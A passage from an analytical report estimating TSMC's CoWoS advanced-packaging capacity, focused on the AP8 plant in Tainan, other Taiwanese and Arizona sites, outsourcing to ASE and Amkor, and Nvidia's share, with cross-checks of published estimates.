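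TSMC rarely confirms these reports. When Anue, a Taiwanese financial news site, asked in 2024 about reported equipment orders for Chiayi, the company said it does not comment on market rumours.

Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024 differ widely. In September 2024, analysts cited by TrendForce expected it to reach about 32,000 wafers a month, or nearly 40,000 with outsourced capacity. Anue's sources said about 40,000 but did not specify whether that included outsourcing. TweakTown's *TSMC to expand advanced packaging capacity at 3 plants* gave an industry estimate of 45,000 to 50,000. Outsourcing could explain the difference between 32,000 and 40,000, but probably not TweakTown's higher range.

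### Converting AP8

China Times published the first detailed timetable for the former Innolux plant in September 2024, in a report relayed by TrendForce. Equipment would arrive from April 2025, trial production would take about another quarter, and the plant would start production in the second half of the year. Supply-chain sources said TSMC had bought the building mainly to avoid a long environmental assessment.

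Chen and Chan report in *TSMC accelerates Fab AP8 project for CoWoS advanced packaging* that by October, TSMC was asking suppliers to speed up the conversion because of demand from Nvidia. Yaxiang, the contractor hired to strip out the old plant, said that planning, design, quotation and dismantling were all under way at the same time, and that the schedule was the shortest for any such expansion in ten years. TweakTown's *TSMC to begin equipment move-in at its biggest CoWoS packaging plant*, which relays these remarks from Liberty Times, gives a figure of 2,000 machines and says installation would probably last until the end of 2025.

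A plant can start some lines while workers are still installing others, so production could still begin in the second half of the year, but that date makes a small start more likely than a full one. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) relayed a forecast of small-scale production by the end of 2025.

In March 2025, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Up AP7 and AP8 Build-Outs, Targets Doubling SoIC Capacity* cited a MoneyDJ report that TSMC had brought AP8's installation forward to April. China Times had reported the same installation date half a year earlier, so the plant was at best back on its original timetable. TSMC inaugurated the plant on April 2, and TVBS News reported that it would add capacity for CoWoS-L and CoWoS-R. The first machines were due that month, so the ceremony probably marked the start of installation rather than production.

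Reports from the end of the year are harder to reconcile. TrendForce's *TSMC's CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked* (2025) reported on December 8, citing Commercial Times, that equipment had begun moving into AP8 that quarter. Taken alone, this would put the plant about six months behind schedule. But three days earlier, Nystedt (2025) wrote in a summary of Taiwanese media that the recent deliveries were for AP8's second phase, P2. If so, the first phase could have received its machines from April as planned.

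Nystedt also described AP8 as a plant that "does CoWoS work", which could refer to current production or just to its purpose. None of these reports gives a date for the first output. The forecast of small-scale production by the end of 2025 is plausible, but nobody has publicly confirmed it.

### The second phase

In January 2026, TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* relayed a Taiwanese report that TSMC would add a P2 plant at AP8 and use both phases for CoWoS. The original story is probably Chen and Chen's *TSMC reshapes advanced packaging expansion, shifting AP8, AP7, and US fab plans*, which attributes the news to supply-chain sources. A January plan to add P2 seems inconsistent with P2 already receiving equipment in December. TSMC may have begun fitting out the space before deciding to use all of it for CoWoS, or the reports may use "P2" for different parts of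 the site.

The decision to use both phases for CoWoS was a change from earlier expectations. In December 2024, supply-chain sources estimated that AP8's floor space could support 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, about half of the CoWoS capacity then forecast for the whole company. Commercial Times concluded that TSMC would use some of the space for other work, including panel-level packaging, optical connections built into the package, and SoIC (system on integrated chips), TSMC's process for stacking dies.

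By June 2026, Tom's Hardware was reporting that AP8 would exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. This estimate, the most specific for any Tainan plant, is at the bottom of the range from eighteen months earlier. TSMC may be filling the building as suppliers expected, or the report may be repeating the old floor-space estimate as a production forecast.

### Estimates for the whole company

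Forecasts of TSMC's total CoWoS capacity rose sharply during 2025, and three more estimates followed in 2026. *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026), from the market research firm IDC, gives a raised target but not exactly when TSMC would reach it. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributes that figure to "market chatter". *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) summarises an article from the Taiwanese site TechNews.

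| Date of report | Period | Wafers per month | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | end of 2026 | 90,000 | TrendForce, from Commercial Times |
| December 2025 | end of 2026 | 120,000–130,000 | TrendForce, from Commercial Times |
| March 2026 | probably end of 2026 | 125,000 | Zeng |
| July 2026 | 2027 | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| September 2026 | end of 2026 | about 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI, from TechNews |
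| September 2026 | 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI, from TechNews |

The estimate for the end of 2026 rose by 33% to 44% in a year and then hardly changed, probably because of delivery times. Packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen, so by the spring of 2026 TSMC must have ordered most of the machines it could install that year.

The figures for 2027 and 2028 are less certain for the same reason. In July, equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide its orders among them, and some feared a price war and late deliveries. A machine ordered in August 2026 would arrive between March and May 2027 at the earliest. TSMC could still reach 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, though probably only late in the year. In January, TrendForce cited sources who considered equipment the main obstacle to faster expansion, especially the vacuum machines that deposit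 thin films of metal.

### Tainan's share

AP8's 40,000 wafers are about 31% of the company-wide total of 130,000. This is the best available estimate of Tainan's share of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026, but it is rough.

The two numbers come from different reports, three months apart, and perhaps from suppliers who count differently. If the total includes 20,000 outsourced wafers, for example, TSMC's own capacity is 110,000 and AP8's share of it rises to 36%. The share may also be higher because Tom's Hardware reported "more than" 40,000 for AP8 and because the calculation leaves out any CoWoS work at AP2. A delay at AP8 would lower the share, as would machines that TSMC has installed but not yet brought into full production.

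AP8 may account for a larger share of the capacity added in 2026 than of total capacity. Commercial Times put capacity at 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month in December 2025, so reaching 130,000 would require another 50,000 to 55,000. If AP8 had barely started production by that December, it would supply at least 70% of the increase. That share falls quickly if its first phase was already producing several thousand wafers a month.

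Fab 14, an older wafer fab in Tainan, could also contribute to advanced packaging. In *TSMC to Cut Fab14 Mature-Node Capacity by 15%-20%*, an analysis from the research firm Counterpoint, Lai (2026) expects TSMC to make this capacity cut by 2028, partly to free resources for advanced packaging. Older lines could be useful for making silicon interposers, which need fab tools but not the newest ones. TrendForce (2026) relays a similar report in *TSMC May Reallocate Select 45–90nm Mature-Node Capacity to CoWoS-Related Production* and adds that TSMC had issued no formal notice.

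### The other packaging sites

TSMC has packaging plants in Taoyuan, Hsinchu, Miaoli, Taichung and Tainan, and a newer one in Chiayi. TechNews' *台積電先進封裝廠 5 地開花，傳評估中科二林設廠未獲證實* (2026) also mentions a possible plant at Erlin, in central Taiwan, which TSMC has not confirmed.

AP6 in Zhunan, Miaoli County, was the main destination for new packaging equipment in 2024, according to Anue. Its second section, AP6B, received an occupancy permit that December. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that AP6 could approach 10,000 SoIC wafers a month. Nobody has published a comparable CoWoS figure, though China Times claimed in 2024 that AP8's capacity would be nine times AP6's. If AP8's capacity is 40,000 wafers, AP6's would be under 4,500, which seems low for a site that had just received so much equipment. The ratio may compare floor space or planned maximum capacity.

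By February 2026, TSMC's AP5B plant in Taichung was at least eight months behind its reported schedule, unless part of the building had already opened. In December 2024, Commercial Times expected the plant to begin operations in the first half of 2025. In February 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds up Expansion in Taiwan* (2026) cited the same newspaper as saying that it was on track for completion that year.

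AP7 in Chiayi will reportedly become TSMC's largest packaging site, but much of it is for processes other than CoWoS. TrendForce's *TSMC Speeds Advanced Packaging* (2025) describes a plan for eight phases. The first and third would concentrate on SoIC, and the fourth would make CoPoS panels from about the end of 2028. The second, which opened first because of the archaeological finds, would package Apple's phone processors using WMCM (wafer-level multi-chip module).

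TMTPost reported in January that TSMC would convert AP7's SoIC line to CoWoS. Five months later, Tom's Hardware still gave an estimate of about 12,000 SoIC wafers a month for AP7B. The reports may concern different lines, but either way AP7's CoWoS capacity is too uncertain to compare with AP8's.

Government officials quoted in Qin and Yang's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026) said the Chiayi site was in mass production by July 2026. The article reports that TSMC will add two plants in the second stage of the site's development. But Focus Taiwan's *TSMC to build 3 more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi Science Park* (2026), from the same weekend, quotes Wu Cheng-wen, the head of Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, as saying three. The county government expects to finish the infrastructure by 2031.

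TSMC makes wafers in Arizona but still sends them to Taiwan for packaging. Liberty Times, cited by TrendForce, reported that TSMC would build a packaging plant on Arizona land it had reserved for a sixth wafer fab, with equipment arriving by the end of 2027 if construction goes well. Amkor is building its own plant nearby and expects to start production in 2028. Neither plant can take over work from the Taiwanese sites before 2028.

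TSMC is speeding up construction. IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) quotes Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, as saying that 13 of those plants are in Taiwan and that the company used to add five or six a year. The total of 25 includes both wafer fabs and packaging plants, so it does not help estimate CoWoS output.

### Work passed to other companies

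TSMC can supply more finished packages without adding complete production lines for all of them. Zeng attributes much of ASE's growth to work that TSMC outsources, mainly mounting modules on substrates and testing dies while they are still on the wafer. TSMC keeps the harder chip-on-wafer steps for most products, but Commercial Times reports that it has outsourced some products with simpler wiring layers and that OSATs have begun to do chip-on-wafer work themselves.

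Equipment sources told the newspaper that ASE's CoWoS capacity would reach 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month "by year-end", more than triple its level at the time. The report appeared in December 2025, and ASE was unlikely to triple its capacity in three weeks, so "year-end" probably means the end of 2026. That would be 15% to 19% of TSMC's estimated 130,000 wafers a month. Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC are also taking orders that TSMC cannot fill, according to AsiaAI.FYI.

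Adding the companies' figures can count the same wafer twice. If TSMC bonds the chips to an interposer wafer and ASE mounts the resulting modules on substrates, both companies have used CoWoS capacity for the same accelerators. An industry total is reliable only if it separates the two stages, which published estimates rarely do.

### Who gets the capacity

Citing equipment suppliers, Chen and Chen report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that Nvidia has booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity for 2026 and 2027. Neither company has published the share.

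In *TSMC and advanced packaging surge fueled by NVIDIA*, Castellano expects demand for CoWoS wafers to rise from about 484,000 in 2025 to 678,000 in 2026. The passage discusses Nvidia, but it is unclear whether the figures cover Nvidia alone. If TSMC's capacity grows steadily from about 77,500 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, it can process roughly 1.2 million that year. The 2026 forecast would be a little over half of that, which fits Nvidia's reported bookings. If it covered all customers, nearly half of TSMC's capacity would be idle during a shortage.

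Castellano also expects more than 7.4 million GPUs in 2026, or about 11 per wafer, which is reasonable for interposers of this size given the losses at the wafer's edge.

Estimates for other customers are much vaguer, and none of the following reports gives a percentage for any customer except Nvidia. Economic Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, names Google, Amazon and MediaTek alongside Nvidia as sources of new orders, and TMTPost describes urgent requests from Google. In September 2026, Chen reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced wafer and packaging capacity, while Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, was getting more 3-nanometre wafers. Apple's position does not imply a large share of CoWoS, because its phone processors use other kinds of packaging.

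### Testing the estimates

Several reports of the same number may share a single source, because TrendForce's news pages, TweakTown and AsiaAI.FYI mostly relay Taiwanese media, which often talk to the same equipment suppliers. Zeng's figure of 125,000 comes from IDC's own tracking of the supply chain, so it supports the Commercial Times range better than another news summary would. That support would be stronger if IDC had published its method or said whether it spoke to different suppliers.

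In late 2024, reports relayed by TrendForce predicted 70,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025, while Anue's sources had expected only 55,000. A year later, Commercial Times put the level at 75,000 to 80,000. The higher forecast was close to that figure, which is some reassurance, but that figure is also an estimate from the same kind of source.

TSMC's packaging revenue is a more independent check on trade estimates of capacity. Those estimates put capacity at 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 at the end of 2024 and about 77,500 at the end of 2025, which implies that average capacity more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Packaging revenue rose by only about two-thirds. Slower growth in phone packaging or new lines not yet running at full speed could explain the difference. If neither does, the wafer estimates for 2025 are too high.

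The company's growth target gives a similar result for 2027. If capacity in 2022 was 7,500 wafers a month, half the trade estimate for 2023, growth of 80% a year would bring it to about 142,000. If capacity instead doubled every year from 2022 to reach 75,000 to 80,000 at the end of 2025, the target growth rate would give 177,000 to 189,000 in 2027. Both results are below the 200,000 that suppliers expect. An official wafer count would reduce the uncertainty more if it listed outsourced work separately, and a figure for AP8 would replace the weakest number in the estimate of Tainan's share.
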